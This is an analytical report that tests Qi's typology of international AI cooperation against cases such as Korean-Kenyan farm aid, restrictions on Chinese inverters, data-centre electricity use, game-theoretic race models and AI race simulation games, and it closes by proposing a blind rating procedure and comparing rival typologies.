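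Korea's aid agency gave $5 million for a four-year project with 2,400 women farmers in three dry counties, according to Nation's *Sh700 million to enrich women in farming*. Mwananchi's *How climate-smart farming has revolutionised women's lives in three counties* highlights two technologies, a planting pit that holds rainwater and a hardy breed of goat. UN Women, which ran the project with the UN's food agency, also lists seeds and other livestock among the supplies (UN Women, 2024).

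Mwananchi reports that the women's incomes and savings rose. To find out how much of such a change a project caused, UN Women's *Evaluating the Impact of Climate-Smart Agriculture Technologies on Women’s Economic Empowerment* (2025) uses a difference-in-difference model, which compares the change among participants with the change among people outside the project. Even an excellent result could show only that the pits and goats helped, not that countries cooperate more readily on AI when the risk is low.

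A separate Korean grant does involve AI. The Korea Green Growth Trust Fund's *Leveraging Digital Technologies for Scaling up Climate Smart Agriculture in Kenya* sets a target of at least 100,000 farmers and includes a commitment to help Kenyan officials use AI and big data. In May 2026, 12 Kenyan officials visited Korea to see how it turns soil data and satellite images into advice for farmers, according to the fund's *Thinking Beyond the System*. The visit was a concrete step, but it falls far short of the grant's target.

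Announcements can make cooperation look further advanced than it is. *Kenya, South Korea sign MoU to transform agriculture* (Kisia, 2024) reported a "landmark" agreement, but the signatories were a Kenyan innovation agency and a Korean company. Such memoranda usually record what the parties hope to do and seldom commit them to spend anything. Mwanzo TV's *Africa Turns to AI as GGGI and ASARECA Forge Climate-Smart Farming Alliance* reports on a workshop in Nairobi in the autumn of 2025, where two international bodies presented AI tools for African farmers that were still only planned.

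Qi's other examples are just as mixed. The memorandum between the European and Chinese transport bodies is an agreement between industry groups, and Qi cites its renewal but no finished project. The EU and Japan completed CPaaS.io, a research project on sharing city data, but it ended before today's language models existed. Siemens's factory in Nanjing is the strongest of the four examples. Engineers planned it with a detailed computer model before it opened in 2022, and Siemens put the productivity gain at 20 percent. But much of the sharing there may be between a German company and its own Chinese business.

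A case from India fits Qi's prediction better. In 2025 the Indian agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. The forecasts used a model from Google and another from Europe's joint weather centre, and researchers at the University of Chicago helped test them. A bad forecast could lead a farmer to waste seed and labour, and everyone can see whether the rain came. Both ratings therefore point to joint development, and partners from several countries did work together, though none of them were rivals.

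### Disputes over Chinese equipment

China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so green technology is also a good example of how rivals behave. Some of the trade looks like joint development. For example, the carmaker Stellantis and the Chinese battery company CATL are investing up to €4.1 billion in a battery plant in Spain. But governments have restricted a lot of other Chinese equipment.

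| Equipment | Restriction | Main official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | In 2024 the US set a 100 percent tariff, and the EU added up to 35.3 percent to its usual 10 percent | Subsidies and unfair trade |
| Software in internet-connected cars | A US rule of January 2025 bans Chinese software from the 2027 models onwards | Spying and remote interference |
| Solar inverters | A Lithuanian law bars Chinese remote access to larger solar, wind and battery sites | Control of the power supply |
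| Batteries | The US military may not buy from CATL, BYD and four other Chinese companies from October 2027 | Security and dependence |
| Grid equipment | A US order of May 2020 restricted purchases from foreign adversaries | Sabotage |

The car tariffs contradict the open markets that Qi expects, but the EU justified its tariffs by pointing to Chinese subsidies, which do not depend on the cars' software, so the tariffs are a poor test of a theory about risk. The other restrictions are a better test, because officials said they feared what the equipment could do.

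### How an inverter becomes a security matter

A solar panel produces direct current, and an inverter turns it into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most new inverters are connected to the internet so that the manufacturer can monitor them and update their software. If an inverter fails, the house loses its solar power until an engineer comes.

Suppose one manufacturer has remote access to 300,000 home inverters of 10 kilowatts each, which together supply 3 gigawatts on a sunny afternoon. The grid operators of continental Europe keep about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of two large nuclear reactors. If somebody switched off all the inverters at once, the loss of power could use up that reserve in seconds, and any further failure could force the operators to cut off customers.

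Some steps on this path have already happened. In November 2024 someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, an incident that turned into a commercial dispute between two suppliers. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese inverters and batteries and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not give the number of devices, so it is weak evidence that anyone planned sabotage.

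Qi lists power grids among the higher-risk uses and expects new technical features to make some lower-risk fields higher-risk. The theory can therefore cover a fleet of solar inverters. Much of the change in risk comes from assessing the whole fleet instead of a single rooftop system, which is still low-risk.

It is harder to rate how easily anyone can identify the danger. Engineers can find a hidden radio by opening the case, and test whether an inverter responds to a command from abroad. But an inverter that switches off on its manufacturer's command is working properly. Lithuania is worried about who might give the command, and no laboratory test could settle that. A state can avoid the problem without learning anything about China's intentions by keeping control of the equipment at home, as the Lithuanian law tries to do.

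*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency, describes AI that monitors grids and transformers for signs of failure. The agency also warns that AI could make cyberattacks easier and more powerful, just as more of the energy system goes online.

### Whether the rating or the politics moved first

In the Norwegian case, a test came first. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, drove a Chinese electric bus into a disused mine to examine it without outside signals. Its engineers found that the manufacturer could reach the bus's battery and power controls to update the software, and could in theory stop the bus. Ruter tightened its security requirements and kept running Chinese buses. This looks much like what Qi would predict, since a danger that testers could identify led to precautions while trade continued.

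Canada's policy on Chinese electric cars changed with its political relations, without any new finding that the cars were safer. In October 2024 the government followed the American lead and put a 100 percent surtax on them. In January 2026, after relations with Washington had worsened, it agreed to let in up to 49,000 a year at a tariff of 6.1 percent, and China agreed to lower its tariffs on Canadian rapeseed.

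Lithuania's case is more like Canada's than Norway's. Its parliament passed the law on remote access in November 2024, six months before Reuters reported the hidden devices. When the law passed, Lithuania had been in a bitter dispute with Beijing for three years over the opening of a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. The dispute helps to explain why Lithuania acted before larger countries with many more Chinese inverters, though the danger could still be real.

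In May 2020, President Trump issued an order declaring an emergency over grid equipment, and President Biden suspended it on taking office in January 2021. Transformers last for decades, so nearly all of those on the grid were the same in both years.

China has treated American cars similarly. In 2021 it barred Teslas from military sites for fear that their cameras could send images abroad. In April 2024 a Chinese industry body announced that Tesla's Chinese-made cars had passed a data security check, and some local authorities lifted their restrictions. The announcement came on the day Elon Musk met China's premier in Beijing, which weakens the case as evidence that audits can reduce suspicion. The audit may have reassured officials, or it may only have given them a respectable reason to lift the restrictions.

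In these cases, politics seems to have had more influence on whose equipment a government distrusted, while technical findings had more influence on which precautions engineers chose. Ruter also tested a Dutch bus and found that its maker could not update it remotely. Most governments test only the equipment they already suspect, so they are likely to find more faults in it.

### How much electricity data centres use

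The equipment in these disputes is becoming part of AI infrastructure. According to the IEA, the power drawn by a data centre full of AI chips can swing by more than half of the centre's rated capacity within a second, and batteries smooth these swings. The agency expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. It also notes that a few producers, notably in China, supply critical inputs for the power equipment, and that trade restrictions have already affected batteries and minerals.

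Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025. World consumption that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7 percent of it. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, which should raise their share to about 3 percent.

Data centres include sites that store photographs and process bank payments as well as sites that focus on AI. Electricity use at the AI-focused sites grew by 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for all data centres and 3 percent worldwide. The International Energy Agency expects consumption at the AI-focused sites to triple by 2030.

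Data centres' electricity use is growing very fast from a small base. The IEA forecasts that world electricity consumption will rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027, more than four times what data centres are likely to add in five years. The effect is larger where data centres are concentrated. The United States, Europe and China account for about 85 percent of data-centre consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). In the United States, data centres are one of the main reasons that electricity demand will grow by almost 2 percent in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026).

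### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines, which needed less coal for the same work, had increased Britain's use of coal. Cheaper power had made engines worth installing in many more places. Qi applies this reasoning to DeepSeek's efficient models, which might reduce the energy needed for each task but still increase total energy use, because cheaper AI would be used more widely.

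The total depends on two numbers:

total electricity = number of tasks × average electricity per task

Suppose an office gives a model 1,000 tasks a day, each using 10 watt-hours, and a new model can do the same tasks for 1 watt-hour each.

| | Tasks a day | Electricity a day |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 10,000 Wh |
| New model, five times as many tasks | 5,000 | 5,000 Wh |
| New model, 15 times as many tasks | 15,000 | 15,000 Wh |
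| New model, five times as many tasks, 50 of them heavy jobs at 200 Wh | 5,000 | 14,950 Wh |

The office saves half its electricity even when it runs five times as many simple tasks, and it would have to run more than ten times as many to cancel the saving. In the last row, only 1 percent of the tasks are heavy, but they raise total electricity use almost as much as 10,000 extra simple tasks would.

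The last row is closest to what has happened. The IEA finds that energy use per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but generating video or running AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If simple text queries to AI replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now.

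The paradox occurs only if greater efficiency causes enough extra use to outweigh the energy it saves. Rising consumption alone does not prove this, because consumption would also have risen if investors had built data centres out of enthusiasm, whatever each task cost. Agents are a plausible example of the paradox, since few people would have paid for thousands of steps of work at 2023 prices, but nobody can observe how much AI people would be using now if the models had stayed inefficient.

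### Is the risk really hard to identify?

Qi's rating has an obvious weak point, because power companies meter and bill data centres for their electricity, and grid operators can see how much power a data centre draws at any moment. Forecasts have also been accurate so far. Data centres' electricity use grew in 2025 in line with the IEA's projections. The agency's central estimate for 2030 was 945 TWh in April 2025 and 950 TWh a year later, although investment had surged in between. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also attributes the small change to shortages in energy and technology supply chains, which were holding construction back.

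According to Qi's table, lower risk that is easy to identify should lead to joint development. But Qi observes that countries mostly act separately on AI's energy use and see little reason to build computing infrastructure together or to prevent an energy crisis jointly. A simpler explanation is that they lack a shared threat. If data centres in Virginia push up electricity bills, people in Virginia pay them, and the Chinese government has no reason to help, even with better measurement.

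The best reply is that a meter measures one building, while Qi is concerned with dangers to the whole system over many years. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup supplies at almost the same moment. The grid suddenly had about 1,500 megawatts more power than it needed, and operators had to act quickly to keep it stable. Switching was a sensible precaution for each data centre, and meter readings from the day before would not have revealed the problem.

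Long-term effects are even harder to see. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035. It also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save about 3 percent of final energy consumption by then. These estimates rest on different assumptions, so subtracting one from the other would not give a forecast. But they are similar enough in size that AI could plausibly raise or lower the world's energy use.

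Much of the information is also private. Companies apply to connect more data centres than they will build, and seldom disclose how much electricity each kind of AI task needs. The IEA calls for more systematic disclosure and reports that open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption.

This reply supports part of Qi's rating. An analyst could divide "the energy used by computing" into narrower topics, as with language models. The electricity drawn by existing data centres is easy to identify, but the long-term effect of AI on energy demand is not. A third topic, the stability of a grid with many data centres, belongs in the higher-risk column because a large blackout can kill people and stop an economy.

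Energy has also become more of a security matter since Qi wrote. The IEA reports attacks on data centres in conflict zones. In *IEA*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) reports that the agency calls the continuing Hormuz crisis the largest energy shock in history. A government short of fuel may worry more about how much energy its data centres use.

### Cooperation that has begun

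Countries that share a grid do cooperate. After a blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the two governments investigated it together, and the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) became mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. NERC reviewed the Virginia incident and in September 2025 issued an alert about large new users such as data centres. This is negative cooperation, and it arises because a failure on one side of the border can cause a blackout on the other. The United States and China don't share a grid, so they lack this reason to cooperate.

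Since 2024 the EU has tackled the shortage of information by requiring the operators of all but small data centres to report their energy use to a common database. In February 2025 France and two UN agencies started a Coalition for Sustainable AI, which 11 countries and 37 technology companies joined. Unlike the EU requirement, the coalition mostly depends on goodwill.

Some governments plan to build computing infrastructure together. In February 2025, France and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a one-gigawatt AI campus in France, estimated to cost €30 billion to €50 billion. That May, American and Emirati companies announced another one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. France has plenty of nuclear power, the Emirates have money and cheap energy, and American companies have the chips, though the US government must license their export. These are announced plans, and the finished sites may be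 smaller. The plans are still evidence against cautious separation, because partners who wanted to avoid depending on each other would be unlikely to make them.

Wider agreement is still difficult. In November 2026 the UN climate conference in Turkey failed to adopt an electrification goal of "35% by 2035". Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, told Carbon Brief that the Hormuz crisis was "turbocharging" electrification anyway. Governments often respond to the same shock separately, by building power stations and grids at home.

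Better disclosure would help decide between Qi's explanation and the simpler one. If companies published how much energy their models use and the United States and China still did not cooperate, poor identifiability could hardly be the main reason. If the two countries began to plan jointly for the load soon after the figures appeared, Qi's case would be much stronger.

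## Testing a classification against incentives and rival explanations

After placing a relation in Qi's table, an analyst should check whether the parties would gain by behaving as the table predicts. The analyst also has to consider what else could explain that behaviour, because a wrong theory can make a correct prediction. For example, countries seldom cooperate on AI's electricity use, and the lack of a shared threat explains this at least as simply as Qi's ratings do.

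### A game with two speeds

Suppose two states are each developing a powerful AI system and can proceed carefully or fast. If both are careful, each gains 5. If only one goes fast, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If both go fast, each has an even chance of winning 10, so its expected gain is 5. But each state that goes fast has an independent chance, p, of causing a disaster, in which case each state loses 20 instead.

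On average, going fast alone is worth 10 − 30p, staying careful against a fast rival is worth −20p, and going fast against a fast rival is worth 25(1 − p)² − 20.

| p | Rival is careful: fast / careful | Rival is fast: fast / careful | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 / 5 | 0.25 / −2 | Fast, whatever the rival does |
| 18% | 4.6 / 5 | −3.19 / −3.6 | The same as the rival |
| 25% | 2.5 / 5 | −5.94 / −5 | Careful, whatever the rival does |

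When p is 10 percent, both states go fast and each expects a payoff of 0.25, although each would get 5 if both were careful. A promise to be careful would not hold unless breaking it carried a penalty. At 18 percent, a believable promise could be enough, because each state wants to match the other. At 25 percent, neither state needs a promise. The thresholds between these games are 16.7 and 20 percent, so a small difference in p can turn one kind of game into another.

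States act on their estimates of p. If the United States believes p is 10 percent and China believes it is 25 percent, the United States goes fast and China stays careful. If China is right, then on average the United States gets 2.5, half of what it would have got by being careful too, and China gets −5.

The game also casts doubt on Qi's expectation of races where the possible harm is severe and hard to identify. If the loss from a disaster is 100 instead of 20, care is the best choice whenever p is above about 4.8 percent. More severe harm therefore makes states more careful, as long as their estimate of p stays the same.

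A race over a severe danger makes sense if governments underestimate p, or if they think losing would be almost as bad as the disaster. Suppose the loser gets −15 instead of nothing. If p is 25 percent, racing against a fast rival is worth −10.2 and staying careful is worth −16.3, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too. An analyst who predicts racing should look for evidence of one of these beliefs, such as officials who describe second place as a catastrophe.

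### What the research models assume and find

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team in the model chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, so it cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh set out to remove this limit in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026).

In the 2016 model, a team's safety level s runs from 0 to 1, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a rival, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If two teams can see each other's ability and one leads by Δ, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most:

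s = Δ ÷ e

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the lead doubles, that chance falls to 20 percent. They found that more teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger, and that it grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities and their own.

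*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a technology race in which two states can wait. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time, and each can see the other's progress. In every period, a state can hold off, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1. If either state reaches the highest level of knowledge, it can use the technology safely.

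In these models, safer technology can make disaster more likely. When Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3, both states always used their most powerful version if it had less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that was behind held off, and above 20 percent the leader did too. Reducing this risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Likewise, in the game with two speeds, if p falls from 25 to 10 percent, both states switch from careful to fast, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 19 percent.

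In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind gambles on its technology if enmity is high and the technology has a fair chance of working. The race then becomes safer if that state catches up. If enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, the state waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Greater enmity never makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues studied only the least risky way the states could play, so real states might do worse.

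China is arguably in this position on frontier models, because its developers are only months behind even though they have far fewer chips. The model cannot show whether closing the gap would make the race safer, because nobody can measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, compared races in which states know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Races were usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increased the chance of winning. When states learned their rivals' capabilities, those that were far apart competed less, while those that were close had more reason to cut corners on safety.

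After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development of frontier AI, Fudenberg and Koh studied when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

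The outcome depends on h, which measures how dangerous it would be for both companies to race forever. α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them.

| Danger | Which behaviour can last |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| h between the two limits | Racing or going at the pace of safety research |
| h above (1 − g)α | Going at the pace of safety research |

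If α is 2, β is 1 and g is half of full speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90 percent of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the companies will slow down for a much smaller danger. Between the two limits, both companies would prefer to slow down together, but neither gains by slowing alone. In one example, the rival never slowed down, and a leader that slowed for a while earned about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing.

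Secrecy makes slowing down harder to sustain. Suppose g is again half of full speed, and a company can speed up for six months before its rival finds out. The company then has a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In part of the middle range, the companies can keep to a slower pace only if the delay before detection is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

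They think these results might also apply to the United States and China. But the companies in their analysis count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. A government that also counted its citizens' deaths would have more reason to slow down, and one that feared military defeat would have less reason to.

### Does identifying the risk help?

None of these models directly tests Qi's claim that states cooperate more when they can identify a risk, because the players already know how dangerous their choices are. The models instead vary what the players know about each other, or how dangerous the technology is.

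The game with two speeds can be used to check the claim if the states are unsure about p. Suppose they think two values of p are equally likely, and a perfect test, whose result both believe, could show which is right.

| Possible values of p | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or 25% | Both go fast, with a 24% chance of disaster | They go fast only if p is 2%, and the overall chance of disaster is 2% |
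| 10% or 40% | Both are careful, with no chance of disaster | They go fast if p is 10%, and the overall chance of disaster is 9.5% |

In the first row, the test warns states that would otherwise have raced, as Qi expects. In the second row, it reassures states that were being careful out of fear, so they start to race and their average gain falls from 5 to about 2.6.

A reassuring test result would not lower Qi's risk level, because that level measures only how severe the harm would be, and a disaster still means a loss of 20 whatever its probability. The table would therefore predict joint precautions in a case where the incentives favor a race. An analyst should ask whether a better test is likely to alarm the two governments or reassure them.

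The effect of knowing a rival's capability depends on the gap between the states. Learning quickly whether a rival has sped up is more reliably helpful, at least in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A monitoring agreement that revealed changes in speed but not exact capabilities might provide most of the benefit with less of the danger, though it may be hard to measure one without the other.

### Games with human players

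Researchers also study AI races through role-playing games. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

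Players usually formed national blocs, with American companies on one side and Chinese companies on the other. Companies told governments that safety mattered but often gave it a low priority in private. Stealing models and research secrets was among the most common moves. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. In many races, the losing side used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Players made agreements to slow down, but trust was hard to establish and deception was common.

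The good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that these outcomes often depended on an agreement that let governments with opposing ideologies keep their autonomy. In terms of the two-speed game, such an agreement makes losing less harmful, so each side has less reason to race.

These findings are based on what three facilitators recalled when an independent specialist questioned them. They describe patterns but don't include the share of games in which each occurred. The designers built the game around a race and meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so racing and catastrophes were to be expected. The players' repeated cheating on agreements they had made voluntarily is more informative.

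The nonprofit AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, a scenario it released in April 2025. In that story, too, China steals an American company's model, and fear of losing the lead pushes Washington to continue despite warning signs. The exercises helped the writers check whether their story was plausible, a lower standard than showing it is likely. In Payne's nuclear crisis games of 2026, language models replaced the human players, so those games are even weaker evidence of how governments would behave.

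### How strong is the evidence for the four types?

Qi chose cases typical of each type and argues that they support the theory. Typical cases are useful for explaining a theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Suppose the two ratings had nothing to do with behaviour, and any relation was equally likely to be any of the four types. A researcher who looked through ten uses of AI for each cell would still have a 79 percent chance of finding a fitting example for all four. If the researcher instead drew one use at random for each cell, the chance that all four would fit is only 1 in 256.

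Qi's language-model case may also be circular, because someone who knows that two countries are racing can easily find reasons to call the technology dangerous and hard to test.

Qi sees no obvious built-in link between the two ratings and treats them as independent. But armies keep their most dangerous systems secret, which makes faults harder for outsiders to find. Severe dangers also attract money for testing, which makes faults easier to find. And Qi's lower-risk category includes uses whose harm people can easily contain, which they are more likely to be able to do if they notice the harm early.

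A strong link between a use's risk and how hard it is to identify would make the table less useful. Suppose 20 of 40 uses are higher risk and 16 of those are hard to identify, while 16 of the 20 lower-risk uses are easy to identify. An analyst who knew only the risk level could guess the other rating correctly for 32 of the 40 uses, so the case for a second rating would depend on the remaining eight.

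Another weak point is that Qi sets the risk levels mainly by reference to official Chinese, American, European and UN documents. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025) argues that defining the risks of AI has become a field of international competition, in which governments and companies promote the definitions that suit them. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers this competition a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology, but it is still a problem for anyone using official documents as data. If a government calls a foreign product dangerous because it has already decided to restrict it, the risk rating will predict the restriction without explaining it.

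### Rating cases without knowing the outcome

A research team could answer most of these objections by having one group rate the risk and another record what states did.

1. List several hundred uses of AI from product catalogues, research papers and military contracts, then draw 80 pairs of countries and uses at random. Do not use news about diplomacy to make the list.
2. Write a technical description of each use as it stood on a fixed date. Leave out the countries' names, but say whether both have nuclear weapons, because that affects how much harm a mistake could do.
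3. Ask one panel to rate the severity of the harm and another to rate how readily a test could find the danger. Recruit both from several countries, including China and the United States.
4. Give a third panel the record of agreements, restrictions, spending and joint projects over the next two years. Let it choose among the four types, "no contact" and "none of these" without seeing the ratings.
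5. Publish the predictions of Qi's table and of its rivals before comparing them with the third panel's answers.

The team should also check that members of the same panel agree more often than chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people rate the severity of 100 uses and agree on 80. If each rated half of the uses higher risk, they would have agreed on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.6, which is respectable. If each rated only ten uses higher risk, they never gave that rating to the same use. They would have agreed on 82 uses by chance, and kappa is −0.11.

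Cases where two theories predict different things are the most informative. Suppose a simple rule, that friends cooperate and rivals compete, makes the same prediction as Qi's table for 50 of the 80 relations. Of the other 30, the table predicts 18 correctly, the simple rule 7, and neither predicts the remaining 5. If the two were equally good, the table would do at least that well only about 2 percent of the time. If the table won by only 13 to 12, the team would not need to rate risks, because the simple rule would do almost as well.

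That calculation counts each relation as separate evidence, but one bad summit could affect twenty relations between Washington and Beijing at once, so the sample needs many pairs of countries.

Hiding the countries' names will not always work, because raters who read about software that could launch nuclear missiles will likely think of the United States and Russia. The team could ask raters to guess the countries and what happened between them, and check whether the table does better among those who guessed correctly. If it does, some of its success probably comes from hindsight.

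The procedure also cannot show that the ratings caused the behaviour. Comparing uses for which a new test appeared during the two years with similar uses for which none did would provide stronger evidence.

### Other explanations of the same behaviour

| Explanation | What should change the relation | Where it differs from Qi |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | A shift in who would gain more | Rivals refuse even a harmless joint project if one would gain much more |
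| Economic dependence | Stronger or weaker trade ties | Countries that need each other hold back even when a danger is severe and hard to identify |
| Domestic politics | Elections, court rulings or pressure from industry | Policy changes although the risk has not |
| Leaders' bargaining | A summit or a concession on another subject | Limits on AI chips loosen in return for rare earths |

In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University (2026) questions the idea that a rising power and an established one are likely to go to war. Cai accepts that AI intensifies the struggle for power but thinks that linked economies, shared dangers and international communities of engineers also restrain the United States and China. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition".

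The part of Cai's argument about shared dangers overlaps with Qi's theory, but the economic part leads to a different prediction. As China replaces American chips with its own, the two economies become less closely linked, so relations should become more hostile even if AI is no more dangerous. Qi's table would predict no change. However, dependence can also cause conflict, which weakens Cai's argument. Both governments have restricted supplies that the other needs.

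Domestic politics explains some events that Qi's ratings do not. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Qi attributes the American refusal to narrow political views, ideological blocs and different preferences about regulation. This explanation is reasonable, but it uses neither property of the risk. The change in American votes on military AI after the 2024 election is a similar case.

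Bargaining between leaders explains Washington's reversal on the H20 better than the ratings do, because the chip had not changed and the two governments were negotiating over rare earths.

Trust between particular countries matters too. Qi notes that the United States works much more closely on military AI with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) than with its other allies. Targeting software made in Canada could be just as dangerous and as easy to test as software made in Italy, so the difference in cooperation must come from something else, such as decades of sharing secrets.

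These explanations can all be partly right. But an analyst who credits the table for every case it gets right, and considers politics only for the rest, will never find out how much the ratings add to the explanation.

### Other ways to sort the relations

Scholars of international relations have long distinguished "high politics", meaning security and survival, from "low politics", such as trade and technical standards. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, applies this distinction to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most kinds of task. Companies build "low AGI" to sell to the public, and states build "high AGI" for defence and intelligence. Max expects practical cooperation on low AGI, but secrecy and distrust over high AGI.

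Max also predicts that cooperation in trade will rarely soften rivalry over security. Engineers and traders deal with each other often and judge their partners by experience, whereas leaders tend to stereotype a distant rival. Max models this argument on a 2020 study by the political scientist Tom Casier, who found that trade and energy ties between the EU and Russia had continued as their security relations got worse. Hostility over security can spread to trade if leaders choose to impose it, for example through sanctions. The EU's sharp cut in Russian gas imports after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits this.

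This distinction is easier to use than Qi's because it needs no technical ratings. It is worse at accounting for the joint promise the United States and China made on nuclear launch, which is among the most sensitive security matters. It also depends on how politicians describe an issue. When they start calling a solar inverter a threat to national security, the inverter moves from low to high politics, but the distinction doesn't explain why they started.

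Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, sorts relations by country. The United States and China are in a race that could decide who leads the world. Almost every other state lacks the chips, data centres and talent to compete at the frontier, and can only choose whom to depend on and on what terms. Späth, who wrote for an Austrian institute in cooperation with the country's defence ministry, thinks many governments waste effort on a race they cannot win. They can get AI that is good enough for their needs because open models have repeatedly caught up with the best ones within months.

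If rivals can copy a breakthrough that quickly, though, coming first may not be worth as much to the United States and China as Späth suggests. Späth does say that rivals may not keep catching up, since leading companies are trying harder to protect their models. This typology is useful for a middle power deciding where to spend money, but less useful for explaining why Washington and Beijing race in one use of AI and cooperate in another.

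Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, plan for several possible futures. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser. The article asks whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds. In four of them, superintelligence is possible:

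| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | A joint limit is plausible but fragile | The United States can afford to slow down alone |
| Easy to copy | A joint limit is still hard to enforce, but shared danger makes it more viable | Slowing down is more attractive, but China might race in secret |

Sullivan and Feldman expect easy copying to help a joint limit because both governments would fear that terrorists or hostile states could get the technology. Qi's table does not include ease of copying, so two technologies with the same severity and identifiability belong in the same cell even if one takes a week to copy and the other ten years.

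But the matrix is a tool for American planners, and it starts from China's choice to race, which Qi is trying to explain. It can help Washington prepare for China to race, but it doesn't show what would make China stop.

The typologies can be compared on particular relations, although some of these predictions are inferences from broad arguments:

| Relation | Qi | High and low politics | Two contests | Eight worlds |
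|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China on nuclear launch | Joint precautions | Secrecy and distrust | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| US and China on frontier models, after a reliable safety test appears | A move towards joint precautions | The race continues | The race continues | Depends partly on how easy the models are to copy |
| France and the US on film recommendations | Cautious separation | Practical cooperation | France chooses whom to depend on | Nothing specific |

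Only the first row has much evidence so far, and that evidence favours Qi if the promise made in Lima did more than restate existing policy. On film recommendations, American services dominate French screens, which looks more like dependence than separation. Nobody can yet check the second row, because no test can reliably show that a frontier model is safe.

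## Choosing measures that fit the type of relation

Once a classification has passed these checks, it can help two governments choose measures to take next. A different obstacle keeps each type of relation from improving, and a measure fits if it deals with that obstacle.

| Type | Main obstacle | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory risk control | Both sides see the danger but could misread each other in an emergency | Crisis lines, notices of incidents, agreed limits |
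| Joint development | One country's data and products may not work with the other's | Shared standards, data and funds |
| Racing and confrontation | Neither side can tell how dangerous the technology is | Common definitions, exchanges of testing methods |
| Cautious separation | Neither side knows what closer contact might cost | Yearly meetings of officials, exchanges of published research |

A hotline suits regulatory risk control because both governments want to avoid the same disaster and mainly need to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes hotlines as a second layer of defence for when prevention fails. An agreed limit goes further, but it will last only if each side can check that the other is complying or has little to gain by breaking it.

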